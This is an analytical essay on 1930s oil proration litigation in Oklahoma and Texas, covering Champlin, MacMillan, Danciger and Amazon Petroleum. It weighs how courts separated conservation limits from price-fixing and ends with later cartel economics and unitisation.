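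The evidence on surface waste was more open to dispute. The losses before 1915 had been enormous, but Kennamer saw no evidence that anyone had used earthen tanks in recent years. The trial court found that a surplus would inevitably go into earthen storage if the state lifted the limits. Both could be right, because the limits may explain why few people had seen oil in pits at the Oklahoma City field. The commission had restricted that field since October 1929, less than a year after its discovery.

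A bigger difficulty is that the argument supports some limit, but not necessarily one as low as 6 percent. The commission applied roughly the same percentage to every well in the field, according to Cotteral and Phillips. Six percent of the field's potential is about 179,000 barrels a day, little more than half of what the pipelines could carry. A shortage of pipelines cannot explain a limit that low, which the commission had set at the amount buyers would take.

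The need to save gas pressure might have justified the same figure, but Butler did not estimate how fast the field could produce before it began to lose oil underground. He could reject Champlin's main claim without an estimate, because the company had demanded its full flow and he only had to show that full flow was wasteful. A producer who asked for 10 percent, with evidence that this would not harm the pool, would have given him a harder case.

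### How the Court avoided the price question

Champlin also argued that the act and the orders regulated prices. Butler put this claim aside without ruling on section 2, because the commission had never used that section and the act provided that if one part was invalid, the rest would remain in force. He thought the other sections formed a complete scheme for preventing waste. Section 2 remains in the Oklahoma Statutes' *Production and sale regulated* (2025).

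The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the trial court's finding that the commission had not meant its orders to fix prices. Butler thought two facts strongly supported the further finding that the orders had not had that effect either. The commission had never limited production below market demand, and the price had fallen from more than two dollars a barrel at the time of the first order to 35 cents at the trial. Because he did not regard the orders as price regulation, he did not need to decide whether oil production was a business "affected with a public interest".

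Kennamer had already objected to severing section 2, arguing that even if a court removes an invalid section from a law, the section is still evidence of what the legislature wanted. He quoted Justice Van Devanter, who had written in an earlier case that such a provision was no less "a key to the intention of the Legislature". Van Devanter was still on the Court in 1932 and joined Butler's opinion, which did not address the point. Kennamer was right about the 1915 legislature, which plainly wanted to stop producers from selling oil cheaply. But section 2 is weaker evidence of what the commissioners wanted when they issued the orders of 1930 and 1931, since they never used it.

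Butler's statement that output had never fallen below market demand is much less reassuring than it sounds because, as Marshall and Meyers objected, "there is demand only at a price". Ray Collins, the umpire who advised the commission on demand at Seminole and elsewhere, testified that he had never looked for buyers below the posted price, which the big purchasing companies announced. He thought it would be nearly impossible to find anyone willing to sell for less.

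In Kennamer's example, buyers might take only 650,000 barrels a day at $1.07 but a million at 75 cents. A commission that capped output at 650,000 barrels a day could truthfully say that it had never limited production below demand.

Defenders of the limits replied that the demand for crude oil hardly depended on its price, because people bought as much gasoline as their driving required. Marshall and Meyers answered that when crude was cheap, speculators stored it in tanks, and it was also burned in furnaces and sold abroad. Even if the defenders were right, their argument would not have helped them much. When buyers want nearly the same amount at any price, a small surplus causes a large fall in the price, so keeping the surplus off the market has a larger effect in supporting the price.

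### What a falling price can show

Butler's other fact was the fall to 35 cents. To measure what a cap does to the price, one has to compare two prices at the same date:

effect of the cap = price with the cap − price without the cap

Butler compared prices at two dates but had no price without the cap, so the fall between them could not show whether the cap had no effect or kept the price from falling further. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that oil would have sold for 20 cents in the summer of 1931 without Oklahoma's limits. The limits would then have raised the price by 15 cents, even though it had fallen by more than $1.65 since they began.

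His starting figure is also doubtful. The commission's first order in the series took effect in August 1927. In Rodgers's figures, the average price for 1927 was only about $1.31, so part of the fall that Butler cited had probably happened before the limits began.

Marshall and Meyers attributed the rest of the decline to competition from states that had not yet organised their own limits. Prices recovered once those states, above all Texas, brought their fields under control. The posted price rose from as low as 18 cents in July 1931 to 62 cents in late August, after soldiers had shut the main fields of Oklahoma and Texas, and to 92 cents by April 1932, the month before the Court ruled. When illegal production undermined the limits the following winter, the price dropped to 44 cents. During the recovery, potential supply was larger than ever and consumption was slackening, so it is hard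 to explain the rise by ordinary market forces.

Marshall and Meyers asked why Butler had stopped at the 35-cent price from the trial and ignored the later rise. He had a reason, because appeals courts normally work from the trial record. But he could not tell from that record what oil would have cost without the limits.

Their evidence shows only that restrictions in several states together, backed at times by troops, raised the price. Before August 1931, Oklahoma was cutting its output while East Texas was flooding the market, and Oklahoma's orders may have done little to raise the price because Texans made up the difference. Butler could therefore have been right that the orders had no great effect up to the trial, though the fall in the price was poor evidence for it.

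### The price orders of 1914 and the shutdown of 1931

Oklahoma officials had tried to control the price more directly before the 1915 act. In 1914 the Corporation Commission used a general antitrust law to forbid anyone to buy oil from certain fields, mainly Healdton and Cushing, below a fixed price. Marshall and Meyers cite these orders from the printed record of the Champlin case, so the justices had them among their papers. The commission describes its work in the two fields that year as restricting drilling and production to prevent waste, when output exceeded what the pipelines could carry. It may well have both fixed prices and restricted output. Section 2 of the act, passed a few months later, looks like a general version of the minimum-price orders.

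According to Marshall and Meyers, the act then went unenforced when oil grew expensive during and after the First World War, and proration returned late in 1926, when the price had fallen to an "uncomfortable level". In the summer of 1927, TIME reported that Collins, then an oil operator, had spent two months trying to persuade others to cut production before giving up and asking the commission for a rule. The commission soon temporarily banned bringing in new wells in some districts, claiming the power to conserve natural resources. According to TIME, the Gypsy Oil Company protested at once that the ban was unconstitutional.

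This timing suggests a price motive but does not prove one. A glut lowers the price and fills the storage pits at the same time, so commissioners who cared only about waste would also have acted when oil was cheap.

Governor Murray's shutdown is much harder to explain as conservation. When crude fell to 22 cents a barrel in July 1931, he turned to the 1915 act and announced that he would close the prorated wells unless buyers paid a dollar. They did not, and on August 4 he declared martial law in the Oklahoma City and Seminole fields. The troops were to stay until the price reached a dollar, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *Hazardous Business*. In his executive order, Murray nevertheless called the shutdown "a measure of conservation". If he had been worried about waste, he could have reopened the wells as soon as pipelines and sound tanks had room for their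 oil, whatever the price.

In mid-August, the Northern Advocate, a New Zealand newspaper, reported only a slight rise in the price (*Oil Production*, 1931). The National Governors Association credits the resulting shortage with raising prices. Oklahoma's supreme court later condemned Murray for using troops in place of the civil authorities.

Murray ordered the shutdown just before the trial court ruled, citing the conservation act as his authority. Kennamer took this as the state's own interpretation of the law and thought it removed any doubt that the law's purpose was to fix prices. Butler did not mention the shutdown, though he could have distinguished it, since Murray did not control the commission and acted after it had issued the orders that Champlin challenged. The lawyer Murray sent to the trial had even called the commission's system of umpires iniquitous. The shutdown is therefore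 weak evidence of what the commissioners wanted, but it shows how easily an official could invoke conservation to demand a price.

### Who had to prove what

The outcome depended heavily on the burden of proof. Cotteral and Phillips required Champlin to prove that the statute was unconstitutional, and resolved doubts in favour of the state. Butler likewise wrote several times that the company had failed to show that the orders were arbitrary, that they rested on unreasonable findings, or that the commission had discriminated against it. The commission did not have to prove that 6 percent was the right figure. Hutcheson had been less trusting in *MacMillan*, where he inferred the Texas commission's purpose from the practical effect of its orders.

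The dispute over the umpires shows how this burden worked. Producers in the restricted fields paid the umpires' salaries, one of which was $24,000 a year, and committees of producers helped to run the system. Kennamer thought it unfair for a man paid by Champlin's competitors to supervise its production. Cotteral and Phillips also condemned the practice, saying that it bred suspicion and distrust, but they found no evidence of favouritism or dishonesty and upheld the orders. Butler agreed, noting that the legislature had provided no money for the work and that the commission could not enforce the limits without staff.

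Champlin's other constitutional claim was that the limits burdened trade between states, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. Butler rejected it because producing oil was a form of mining, which the law of the time treated as a local activity even when the owner shipped the product out of the state immediately.

He left Champlin free to sue again if it could prove different facts. Conditions in an oil field change, he wrote, and a percentage that is valid at one time may be unjust and arbitrary at another. Marshall and Meyers read this passage as implying that a court might block an order if someone showed that it affected the price. They expected such challenges to fail, because the effects on price and on conservation were too closely linked to separate.

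Oil executives took the ruling as broad support. TIME reported in 1932 that industry leaders expected other states to act against "physical as well as economic waste". Butler's reasoning had been about physical waste, but his conclusion referred to all "the wastes specified in § 3", which include economic waste. He never said whether preventing economic waste alone would have justified a limit.

### Why the penalties failed

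The state lost on one part of the case, section 9 of the act. That section allowed a court to place a producer's wells under a receiver for "violating the provisions of this act". The receiver would run the wells and sell the oil, and the act set no date for returning the wells. Butler therefore treated the section as a punishment, and held that it violated due process because the punishable conduct was defined too vaguely.

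Section 9 applied to violations of the act itself, not of the commission's orders, so a producer would have had to work out for himself whether he was committing "waste". The U.S. Supreme Court found that the term had no settled meaning in the common law, and no meaning in the oil industry definite enough to guide people who knew how to operate wells. Butler compared the act to a bare command not to operate wells in any way "detrimental to the public interest". To work out his proportionate share under section 4, a producer would also have had to measure every well in the field regularly, including his competitors'.

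Cotteral and Phillips had also given the example of an operator who must choose between two approved ways of running a well but cannot predict exactly what either will do underground. They thought it unreasonable to expose him to severe penalties if the method he chose turned out to leave oil behind.

The trial court had also declared invalid section 8, under which violators of the act faced a fine of up to $5,000, 30 days in jail or both. Butler removed that part of the decree because nobody had shown that Champlin was likely to be prosecuted.

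The Supreme Court of Oklahoma had been far more confident about the word "waste" in *Julian*. Green pointed out that the state maintained a great school of petroleum engineering, and that the commission could consult experts if it needed help with the terms. That answer is reasonable when an agency holds a hearing, applies the word to a particular field and issues an order with a numerical limit, but it does little to help a producer who has to guess what a court will later decide. For the same reason, it matters whether an AI bill penalises a breach of a general duty or of a specific order.

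The state could still enforce the limits after the ruling. The commission could fine a producer up to $500 a day for disobeying its orders, and a producer who had received an order knew how many barrels he was allowed.

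## Why Texas courts struck down the same kind of limit, then upheld it

Champlin's challenge to Oklahoma's limits failed, but Texas producers had more success against the Railroad Commission. Between July 1931 and February 1934, federal judges in Texas blocked some of the commission's caps and upheld others. Hutcheson sat in the main cases and wrote the published opinions. In the last one, he maintained that all the rulings were consistent in principle.

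The rulings make most sense as answers to three separate questions: whether the legislature had authorised what the commission was trying to do, whether the evidence connected the cap to physical waste, and whether the commission had divided the cut fairly among the owners. A court could strike down an order on any of these grounds.

### MacMillan's wells

The order that Alfred MacMillan challenged in 1931 limited his East Texas wells to about 3 percent of what they could produce. He proved that he was already holding output far below capacity, unlike Champlin, and that he was operating carefully, without harming his neighbours' sands. The commission therefore could not win simply by showing that wide-open wells were wasteful.

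Most of his evidence about the commission's purpose came from the commission itself. Its orders since August 1930 and the testimony of its chairman, Terrell, gave overproduction and the disorder it caused in the oil business as the reason for the limits. In May 1931 the chief oil and gas supervisor, Parker, had written to the companies that bought and transported East Texas oil. He urged them to buy from producers who obeyed the limits, at prices "as near the posted price as possible", and to refuse everyone else's oil. The letter could have been meant only to enforce the limits, since producers were more likely to obey if doing so helped them sell their oil, but it was also consistent with the rest of the evidence.

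The commission's method also weakened its case. The commission gave each unit of 20 or 40 acres the same allowable output, whether the unit had one well or ten. One witness testified that the commission, which had made no tests, had set the total for the field "so low as definitely to be on the safe side".

Hutcheson declared the order void as to MacMillan because the commission had no authority to make it. The statute excluded economic waste and did not mention proration, and he held that the commission could not give itself a power by claiming it in its own orders. He did not decide MacMillan's constitutional claims or whether the legislature could authorise such a limit.

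### The Act of August 1931

They did nearly the opposite. Many producers had campaigned for a stronger conservation law early in 1931, but the legislature refused to pass one in its regular session, according to *Economics*, a review of that year's proration in Texas. A special session was just beginning when Hutcheson ruled. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission says many Texans at the time were suspicious of any measure that might help big business or raise the price of gasoline.

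The new act gave the commission clear authority to prorate a whole field to prevent physical waste, and required it to divide the permitted output fairly among the wells. It also forbade the commission to try, "directly or indirectly", to limit output to market demand, the figure it had been using to set the caps.

Governor Sterling then sent soldiers into East Texas and imposed his own production rules. According to *Amazon Petroleum Corporation v. Railroad Commission* (Hutcheson, 1934), a federal court ordered the governor and the troops to stop, but gave the commission another chance to administer the field under the new act. When the commission resumed control, it cut East Texas's permitted output to 325,000 barrels a day.

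### A state court reads the old law differently

Meanwhile, a case about the old law was moving through the Texas courts. The Danciger Oil & Refining Company had 42 wells in the Panhandle, in the far north of the state, that could produce about 5,200 barrels a day. In January 1931 the commission limited the Panhandle district to 40,000 barrels, half the allowable it had set the previous August. It limited Danciger to about a quarter of its capacity. The commission openly stated in its order that the limits would bring production down to market demand. Danciger, like Champlin, refined its own oil and had no surplus to store.

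In *Danciger Oil & Refining Co. v. Railroad Commission* (1932), the Texas Court of Civil Appeals upheld the order. The judges thought the legislature probably used "economic waste" to mean an owner's business losses, such as spending more on a well than it would ever earn. They agreed that the commission could not set out to control prices, but said it could use market demand to decide how far to cut output if a surplus was causing physical waste.

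The evidence showed that Panhandle wells could produce 140,000 barrels a day, while buyers would take only about 40,000. Some 18 million barrels had accumulated in storage. Several major buyers had left the district in November 1930, so about 220 leases had no outlet for their oil, while others produced at rates up to full capacity. The court found that these uneven withdrawals were causing waste underground.

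The judges relied mainly on the evidence of underground waste. They doubted they could have upheld the order if storage had been the only problem, because the order did not prohibit storage. The evidence they relied on is a good reason to make every owner slow production proportionally, but it is weaker evidence that 40,000 barrels was the right total. The choice of total was also the weak point in *Champlin*.

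Danciger relied on *MacMillan*, but the Texas Court of Civil Appeals declined to follow it because *MacMillan* rested entirely on the meaning of a Texas statute, and state judges do not have to accept a lower federal court's reading of state law. The Texas court also rejected Hutcheson's view that the benefits of proration were largely speculation, citing the Panhandle evidence and the fact that Oklahoma, Kansas and California had all authorised the method. Both courts accepted that the commission could not act to support prices, but they disagreed about whether a cap set at market demand showed that it was doing so.

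### East Texas at 325,000 and 375,000 barrels

In July 1932 a group of East Texas producers asked for a temporary injunction to stop the Railroad Commission from enforcing the 325,000-barrel cap while the case continued. They had strong evidence about the cap's purpose. A committee of the oil states had agreed to limit American output to 2,376,000 barrels a day, with 900,000 from Texas. Witnesses testified that the commission had signed the agreement on condition that it would cooperate only as far as the law allowed.

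Hutcheson (1932), in *People's Petroleum Producers v. Sterling*, thought only a blind person could deny this cooperation. He still refused the injunction, holding that courts could judge an order's purpose only by its operation and effects. The new act allowed proration across a whole field, and the court presumed that the commission had followed the act. The producers had not yet offered enough evidence to overcome that presumption.

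Three months later the same judges blocked a looser cap. The commission had raised the East Texas allowable to 375,000 barrels against its advisers' opinion and without taking any supporting evidence. It had then cut the other Texas fields by a total of about 50,000 barrels. That cut may be the strongest evidence that the commission was defending a fixed total for Texas. If engineers had found that East Texas could safely produce another 50,000 barrels, the commission would have had no reason to take them away from other fields.

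The engineers disagreed about whether water or gas drove the oil to the wells. The commission's experts said it was water, and that slow production let the water follow closely behind the oil. The producers' experts said it was gas. Owners had taken about 200 million barrels from the field by then. The commission's side believed that water had replaced nearly all of that oil, while the producers' side estimated that it had replaced 60 million barrels.

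In *People's Petroleum Producers, Inc. v. Smith*, Hutcheson (1932) complained that the witnesses were all equally sure of themselves, and he preferred to rely on undisputed facts. The commission had never tested how much each producer could take without harming the field, and had prevented others from testing. It had always set the allowable at a figure that kept Texas within its agreed share of the national market. He concluded that no reasonable person could think the orders were designed to prevent physical waste or had any real relation to preventing it.

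The commission had also divided the allowable equally among more than 8,000 wells, which gave each about 47 barrels a day. Some wells could produce no more than 200 barrels a day, and others could produce 30,000. A 200-barrel well could run at nearly a quarter of its capacity, while a 30,000-barrel well was limited to less than 0.2 percent.

The producers who sued had wells near the middle of the field, where the sand was thickest. The sand thinned to nothing towards the east, and water was rising from the west. Hutcheson accepted that equal quotas would let the eastern wells take oil from under the plaintiffs' land, and that the advancing water would later flood the plaintiffs' wells and drive still more of their oil east. The act of 1931 required a fair division, so this order would have been unlawful even if the commission's only aim had been conservation.

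In July the producers sought quick relief on an incomplete record. By October the judges had heard a full trial and seen the commission change the cap without any engineering reason. The size of the cap had little to do with the different results.

### Whether an official's motive should matter

*Legal Aspects of Limitation of Oil Production to Market Demand* (Hardwicke, 1932) reports that opponents called market-demand limits a scheme by the big purchasing companies to fix prices and create a monopoly. In *MacMillan*, the defence argued that even a proven price motive would not matter. It said the order should stand if it prevented physical waste fairly and adequately, even if the commission had announced that its main purpose was to reduce supply.

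There are good reasons for this. An order saves the same amount of oil regardless of why officials signed it. Commissioners may also have several motives at once, and a court can easily mistake the one they mention most for the real one. If judges strike down a useful order because of the commissioners' motives, the commission can reissue it with a better explanation, and the field loses oil in the meantime.

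MacMillan's lawyers conceded that motive was immaterial if an order had a substantial relation to preventing physical waste, but they would not accept an order that prevented some waste only by accident. Shutting every well in Texas would prevent some physical waste, so if any incidental saving were enough, the legislature's exclusion of economic waste would have had almost no effect.

The two sides were therefore arguing mostly about how much waste prevention an order needed. In the earlier example, the pool had an efficient rate of 40,000 barrels a day and a market for 25,000. Both sides could accept a cap of 40,000, even if the commissioners privately hoped it would raise the price. With a cap of 25,000, MacMillan's lawyers would have wanted a conservation reason for the further cut from 40,000.

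Motive is also evidence of whether the commission used its own judgement. Judges deferred to the commission because they assumed it had applied that judgement to conditions in the field. If it had taken the number from a market quota, they had no such judgement to defer to. Hutcheson reasoned roughly this way in October 1932, when he found that the commission had chosen its figure first and then produced engineering theories to defend it.

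He insisted that he was using motive only to understand what the orders did. That distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In July he had put aside the evidence of cooperation with the other oil states, but in October much the same evidence helped persuade him that the cap had no real connection with waste. The new facts about the 375,000-barrel order justified some of that change, but those facts were partly about motive too.

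### A new statute and the old division

Soon after the October ruling, the legislature met in another special session. By then more than half of the state's income came from petroleum taxes, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, and Terrell testified that court rulings were destroying the East Texas field. The act of November 1932 removed the ban on market-demand limits. According to its official caption in the legislature's records, it also let the Railroad Commission require sworn statements about how much oil the market would take.

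This largely settled the question of authority, but the commission kept dividing the East Texas allowable equally among wells. In a third, unpublished *People's* case, the judges blocked the order again for that reason alone. Hutcheson later described the next group of suits, at Fort Worth, where some producers thought the cap too high and others too low. By then the commission had divided the allowable according to each well's capacity, and the judges refused the injunction immediately, without a written opinion.

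Danciger's dispute returned in August 1933, this time in federal court. The company had produced without restriction for much of the litigation because both sides had agreed to allow it until a final ruling. The new Panhandle order capped production at roughly 44,000 barrels a day, allocated according to capacity. The commission estimated that this was a little less than a third of what the field could produce, while Danciger put it at about half.

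Danciger argued that the commission should drop the cap and require each well to keep to a proper gas-oil ratio. It also complained that the commission let other owners in the same reservoir use enormous amounts of gas to produce very little oil. If so, Danciger was being made to hold back its oil to save pressure that its neighbours were using up. Kennamer had found the same weakness in Oklahoma's defence of its limits.

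In *Danciger Oil & Refining Co. of Texas v. Smith*, Hutcheson (1933) was inclined to think that Danciger had the stronger engineering argument. He still upheld the order, because the court could interfere only if no reasonable official could have believed that the cap would help to prevent waste, and the evidence did not show this.

He also read the new market-demand clause narrowly. He thought it let the commission prevent surplus production that would lead to physical waste, but not adopt an arbitrary or agreed figure as part of a scheme to control prices. He did not decide whether the legislature could have authorized the commission to control prices this way. So even after November 1932, a producer with strong enough evidence of price-fixing might still have won.

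Higher courts did not settle the disagreement between *MacMillan* and the state's *Danciger* ruling. In December 1932 the U.S. Supreme Court ordered the *MacMillan* suit dismissed without discussing its merits, citing earlier cases about moot disputes, in which a decision would no longer have any practical effect. In February 1933 the Texas Supreme Court threw out the state ruling in *Danciger Oil & Refining Co. of Texas v. Railroad Commission of Texas* (1933) because the commission's order had expired. That December the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the federal *Danciger* ruling in *Danciger Oil & Rfg. Co. v. Smith* (1933), after both sides agreed that the case was moot. The commission's orders often lasted only a few months, and appeals took longer.

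### Amazon Petroleum and the 400,000-barrel cap

*Amazon Petroleum*, decided in February 1934, concerned an East Texas cap of 400,000 barrels a day. By then, the Secretary of the Interior was allocating oil production among the states under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which set up codes for whole industries. He used estimates from the Bureau of Mines, and the Texas commission had accepted the federal figure for Texas.

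The producers called this a surrender of the state's powers and argued that the commission had measured the wrong kind of demand. The Texas statute referred to market demand, which normally means the crude oil that buyers want at the well. The federal code used consumer demand, meaning the crude needed to make the gasoline and other products that people consume. A government economist explained in an affidavit that refiners had more capacity than the market required, so limits based on their orders for crude had repeatedly led to too much gasoline.

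Hutcheson criticised the commission for wavering but found no surrender. He took the second argument more seriously, and doubted that a finding about consumer demand satisfied the statute. The commission's lawyers had asked him to uphold the cap as a market-demand order, regardless of its effect on waste. He decided neither question, because he thought physical waste alone was enough to uphold the cap.

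Engineers had run many tests in the field and in laboratories since the trials of 1932, and some of the earlier theories had failed. Everyone now admitted that East Texas needed some restriction, though they disagreed widely about how much. Hutcheson said he could not tell how far the experts' views reflected the interests of the people paying them. But the commission's evidence was too substantial to dismiss, and a reasonable official could have reached the same conclusion.

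District Judge Bryant dissented. He had sat with Hutcheson in *MacMillan* and in both published *People's* cases, and he agreed with Hutcheson's account of what those cases had decided. But he thought the facts showed the same quota scheme as before, "in clearer and more vivid detail". Bryant called its purpose prohibited, which was no longer true because the legislature had repealed the ban. He also called the purpose unauthorised, which followed fairly well from what Hutcheson had written about price schemes six months earlier.

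### What had changed since 1931

The table sets out how the judges answered the three questions in each case.

| Case | Cap, barrels a day | Purpose authorised? | Link to physical waste? | Fair division? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MacMillan*, July 1931 | 1,455 for wells that could produce 50,000 | No; the statute excluded economic waste | Only accidental; the commission had made no tests | Not decided | Void as to MacMillan |
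| *Danciger v. Railroad Commission*, 1932 | 40,000 for the Panhandle | Yes, with demand as a measure for preventing waste | Yes | Yes | Upheld, later dismissed as moot |
| *People's v. Sterling*, July 1932 | 325,000 for East Texas | Presumed | Presumed | Presumed | Temporary injunction refused |
| *People's v. Smith*, October 1932 | 375,000 for East Texas | No; the statute banned market-demand limits | No | No; equal shares by well | Blocked |
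| Third *People's* case, after November 1932 | Not known | Demand could now be considered | Not the deciding issue | No; equal shares by well | Blocked |
| *Danciger v. Smith*, August 1933 | About 44,000 for the Panhandle | Yes, to prevent physical waste | A reasonable official could think so | Yes; by capacity | Upheld, later dismissed as moot |
| *Amazon Petroleum*, February 1934 | 400,000 for East Texas | Yes for physical waste; market demand undecided | A reasonable official could think so | Yes | Upheld |

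The East Texas cap upheld in 1934 was only about 7 percent higher than the one blocked in October 1932. The change in the law explains much of why the outcomes differed. In 1932 the statute barred the commission from even trying to match output to demand. By 1934 the statute required it to consider demand, so evidence that it had done so no longer proved that it was acting illegally.

The fairer division of output also mattered. After the legislature lifted the ban, Hutcheson records the judges blocking only one East Texas cap, which still gave every well the same share. They upheld the Panhandle order even though Hutcheson was inclined to agree with the producer's engineers. New tests strengthened the case for restricting East Texas, but they did not establish that 400,000 barrels was the right figure, and the court did not require proof of that.

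Hutcheson also became more willing to defer to the commission. In October 1932, when two sets of engineers contradicted each other, he rejected the commission's theories outright. In 1934 he treated a similar dispute as a reason to leave the decision to the commission. Better tests and a broader statute justify at least part of this shift.

Hutcheson's account in *Amazon* makes the cases look more consistent than they were. He wrote that he had blocked the 375,000-barrel order "first and mainly" because it divided the oil unequally, and that he had not thought the total itself confiscatory. But in his 1932 opinion, he had put the forbidden market purpose first and found the total far below anything the evidence could justify. The later account made it easier to uphold a similar total once the commission had changed how it divided the oil.

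## How to tell a conservation limit from a price limit

By the 1970s an oil state could restrict a pool for several reasons at once. McDonald (1973), in *Unit Operation of Oil Reservoirs As an Instrument of Conservation*, reports that Texas, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Kansas and New Mexico held each pool to the lowest of three figures:

pool's allowable = the smallest of (its maximum efficient rate, its share of statewide market demand, the capacity of transport and marketing facilities)

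A cap at the efficient rate is easy to defend as conservation. A cap at pipeline capacity is nearly as easy to defend, because there is nowhere safe to put any more oil. The dispute is about pools where market demand was the lowest of the three figures and so set the cap. *Economic Aspects of Oil Conservation Regulation* (Lovejoy and Homan, 1967) covers efficient recovery and excess capacity in separate chapters, but a commission could address both with one limit in a single order.

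No court adopted a checklist for telling the two kinds of limit apart. The lawsuits and the later economic studies suggest five questions to ask:

| Question | Answer that suggests conservation | Answer that suggests price support |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the number come from? | Tests of the reservoir, or a count of pipelines and tanks | Buyers' stated needs, or a share of a national quota |
| Which pools does it cover? | One pool, or pools that share pipelines and tanks | Pools that share only a market |
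| Who is exempt? | Wells whose oil would be lost for good if they stopped | High-cost wells generally, or wells that waste gas |
| What makes the cap change? | New tests, pipelines or storage | Demand and price |
| Would a narrower rule save the same oil? | No | Yes |

### The source of the number

Hutcheson noted in 1931 that outside East Texas, the Texas Railroad Commission openly based its orders limiting output on nominations, the buyers' statements of how much oil they would agree to take.

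The federal quota at issue in *Amazon Petroleum* was part of a wider system. According to Libecap's *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972* (1989), the Bureau of Mines forecast national demand for crude each month and divided the total among the states in time for each to set its next monthly allowable. A demand forecast contains no information about the pressure or water in any particular pool. Libecap calls the arrangement a government-sponsored cartel.

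Alberta kept the different reasons for its limits more visible. As Rathwell describes the system in 1965, buyers' nominations for the coming month fixed the total for the province. The conservation board then gave every well an "economic allowance", based on current costs and scaled to the well's depth, and divided what was left:

residual demand = total nominations − sum of all economic allowances

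Suppose buyers nominated 100,000 barrels a day and the allowances came to 40,000 (invented figures). The board would divide the other 60,000 by a formula that took account of each well's maximum permissive rate, the rate at which it could produce without damaging the pool. Engineers therefore helped decide who got the remainder, and their rates also capped most wells' output, but they did not set the total. Anyone could compare a well's maximum permissive rate with its permitted output to see how much of the cut in its production was due to the reservoir and how much to the market. A Texas producer received only an allowable and had to sue and call engineers to find this out.

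### Pools that share only a market

Oil cannot flow from one pool to another, so a production limit covering many pools needs a justification other than drainage. A Texas appeals court had to find one in *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Continental Oil Co* (1941). The commission had limited the whole state to about 1,800,000 barrels a day and divided that total among the fields. Continental was the only producer in the Conoco-Driscoll field. By Continental's figures, the order kept the field's output more than 1,000 barrels a day below what it could produce without waste and about 3,000 below what buyers wanted from it.

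This was about as clean a test as the oil industry could provide, because nobody else could tap Continental's reservoir. The company had no neighbours in the field to drain and every reason to look after the oil. Walker accepted that the case raised no question of correlative rights within the field. He also treated it as undisputed that Texas as a whole could produce far more oil without waste than producers could sell.

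Walker upheld the order anyway, on two grounds. Production above the state's total demand would fill storage and cause oil to be lost from it. A glut would also push prices so low that owners would plug small wells and abandon the oil in them. The trial court had found for Continental, but Walker held that judges had to accept the findings the commission was presumed to have made if reasonable evidence supported them.

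Neither ground had much to do with the Conoco-Driscoll field. Continental had customers under contract, so its extra oil would have gone to refineries, and any surplus would have appeared in some other field. The commission could have prevented that surplus by cutting the other field's output. In effect, the order decided whose oil would be sold. Walker was fairly open about this, writing that Continental could not use its control of a pool to "seize a lion's share of the state allowable". He worried that a large company might buy most of East Texas and then claim the same freedom.

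That is a reasonable concern about fairness, and the Texas statute did tell the commission not to discriminate between pools. But fairness here is about how to divide a market. The small-well argument is closer to conservation, but it still depends on holding up the price.

Continental did not challenge the ceiling of 1,800,000 barrels itself, so Walker assumed that it was lawful. The case therefore shows how a Texas court defended dividing a statewide total, but leaves open whether the total would have been upheld if challenged.

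### Exemptions for costly wells

The order challenged in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Rowan & Nichols Oil Co.* (1940) limited ordinary wells to 2.32 percent of their "hourly potential". Marginal wells, which their owners would have had to abandon early under such a cut, could produce up to 20 barrels a day. This exemption is physically sound because plugging a weak well may permanently lose the oil around it, whereas a strong well can usually produce its oil later.

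An exemption for weak wells easily becomes an exemption for expensive ones. Texas law let pumping wells produce 40 barrels a day, which by the end of 1932 was more than free-flowing East Texas wells were allowed. Libecap and Wiggins report that firms responded by putting pumps, at $3,500 each, on wells that flowed by themselves. The pumps qualified these wells for the higher limit but saved no oil.

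Alberta's economic allowance had a similar defect. Rathwell explains that some wells could not have covered their costs at the maximum permissive rate, and that the board introduced the allowance partly to keep them open. So a well could legally produce faster than the board's own engineers thought harmless. An agency concerned only with physical waste would not allow this unless closing the well would lose even more oil.

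Libecap and Wiggins argue that commissions chose quotas to win the consent of producers, especially small ones, and accepted higher costs to get it. In the Yates field in West Texas, operators had eventually agreed privately to divide output by acreage. When the state took over, it based half of each quota on the number of wells, and operators promptly drilled 51 more for $750,000.

Favouring costly wells is also an odd policy for a cartel, which would profit most by producing from its cheapest wells and shutting the others. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization*, conclude that Texas politics gave high-cost producers an advantage and so reduced the cartel's total net profits. An exemption of this kind is therefore good evidence that something besides conservation shaped the order, though it may have been small producers' votes as much as the price.

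### Caps that followed demand

A pool's efficient rate can change as its pressure falls or as engineers learn more about it, but not because motorists buy less gasoline. MasterResource, a blog that advocates free energy markets, recounts that Texas, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Kansas raised their allowables to 100 percent in the early 1970s, when conditions reversed and prices rose. Under the rule McDonald describes, dropping the market-demand limit would still leave each pool subject to its efficient rate. The states had apparently needed the market-demand limit only while there was a surplus to keep off the market.

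The timing of a limit fits either purpose, as it did when Oklahoma revived proration in the 1920s, because a surplus both lowers prices and fills storage pits. How officials respond to new storage is better evidence of their purpose. If they care only about spilled and evaporated oil, they should raise the cap when someone builds sound steel tanks, even if the price is falling. Officials who care about price will worry about new tanks, because stored oil can come onto the market later.

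McDonald wrote that the states restrained production to market demand "implicitly at the going price" and so supported that price. Older oilmen remembered how each big discovery used to wreck the local market for a year or two, and they valued the system for preventing this. Despite this price support, McDonald thought the conservation rules as a whole had helped both the industry and the public.

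### Whether a narrower rule would do

Texas legislators were able to define waste more precisely. The gas chapter of the Texas Legislature's *Natural Resources Code* lists running an oil well at an inefficient gas-oil ratio and producing gas beyond market demand as separate kinds of waste. A limit on the gas-oil ratio preserves reservoir pressure without capping total output, and both Danciger and Judge Kennamer had asked why the commissions did not rely on one.

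However, a ratio limit doesn't help an owner who has no buyer and whose oil is draining to a neighbour who has one. A state could address this by ordering buyers to purchase proportionally from every well in the field, which the industry called ratable taking. Kansas tried this with natural gas, but Rathwell reports that the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order because it invaded federal authority over the gas trade, so even a well-aimed rule could fail for reasons unrelated to waste.

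McDonald's preferred remedy was to run each pool as a unit. The owners agree on fixed shares of the costs and revenue, or the state imposes them, and one manager operates the whole field. An owner with a 10 percent share gets 10 percent whichever well the oil comes from, so nobody gains by pumping faster than a neighbour. The manager will slow production whenever the oil is worth more later than now, after allowing for interest. McDonald wanted this to replace both well-spacing rules and output caps, leaving only environmental rules and temporary restraints on new fields while engineers explored them.

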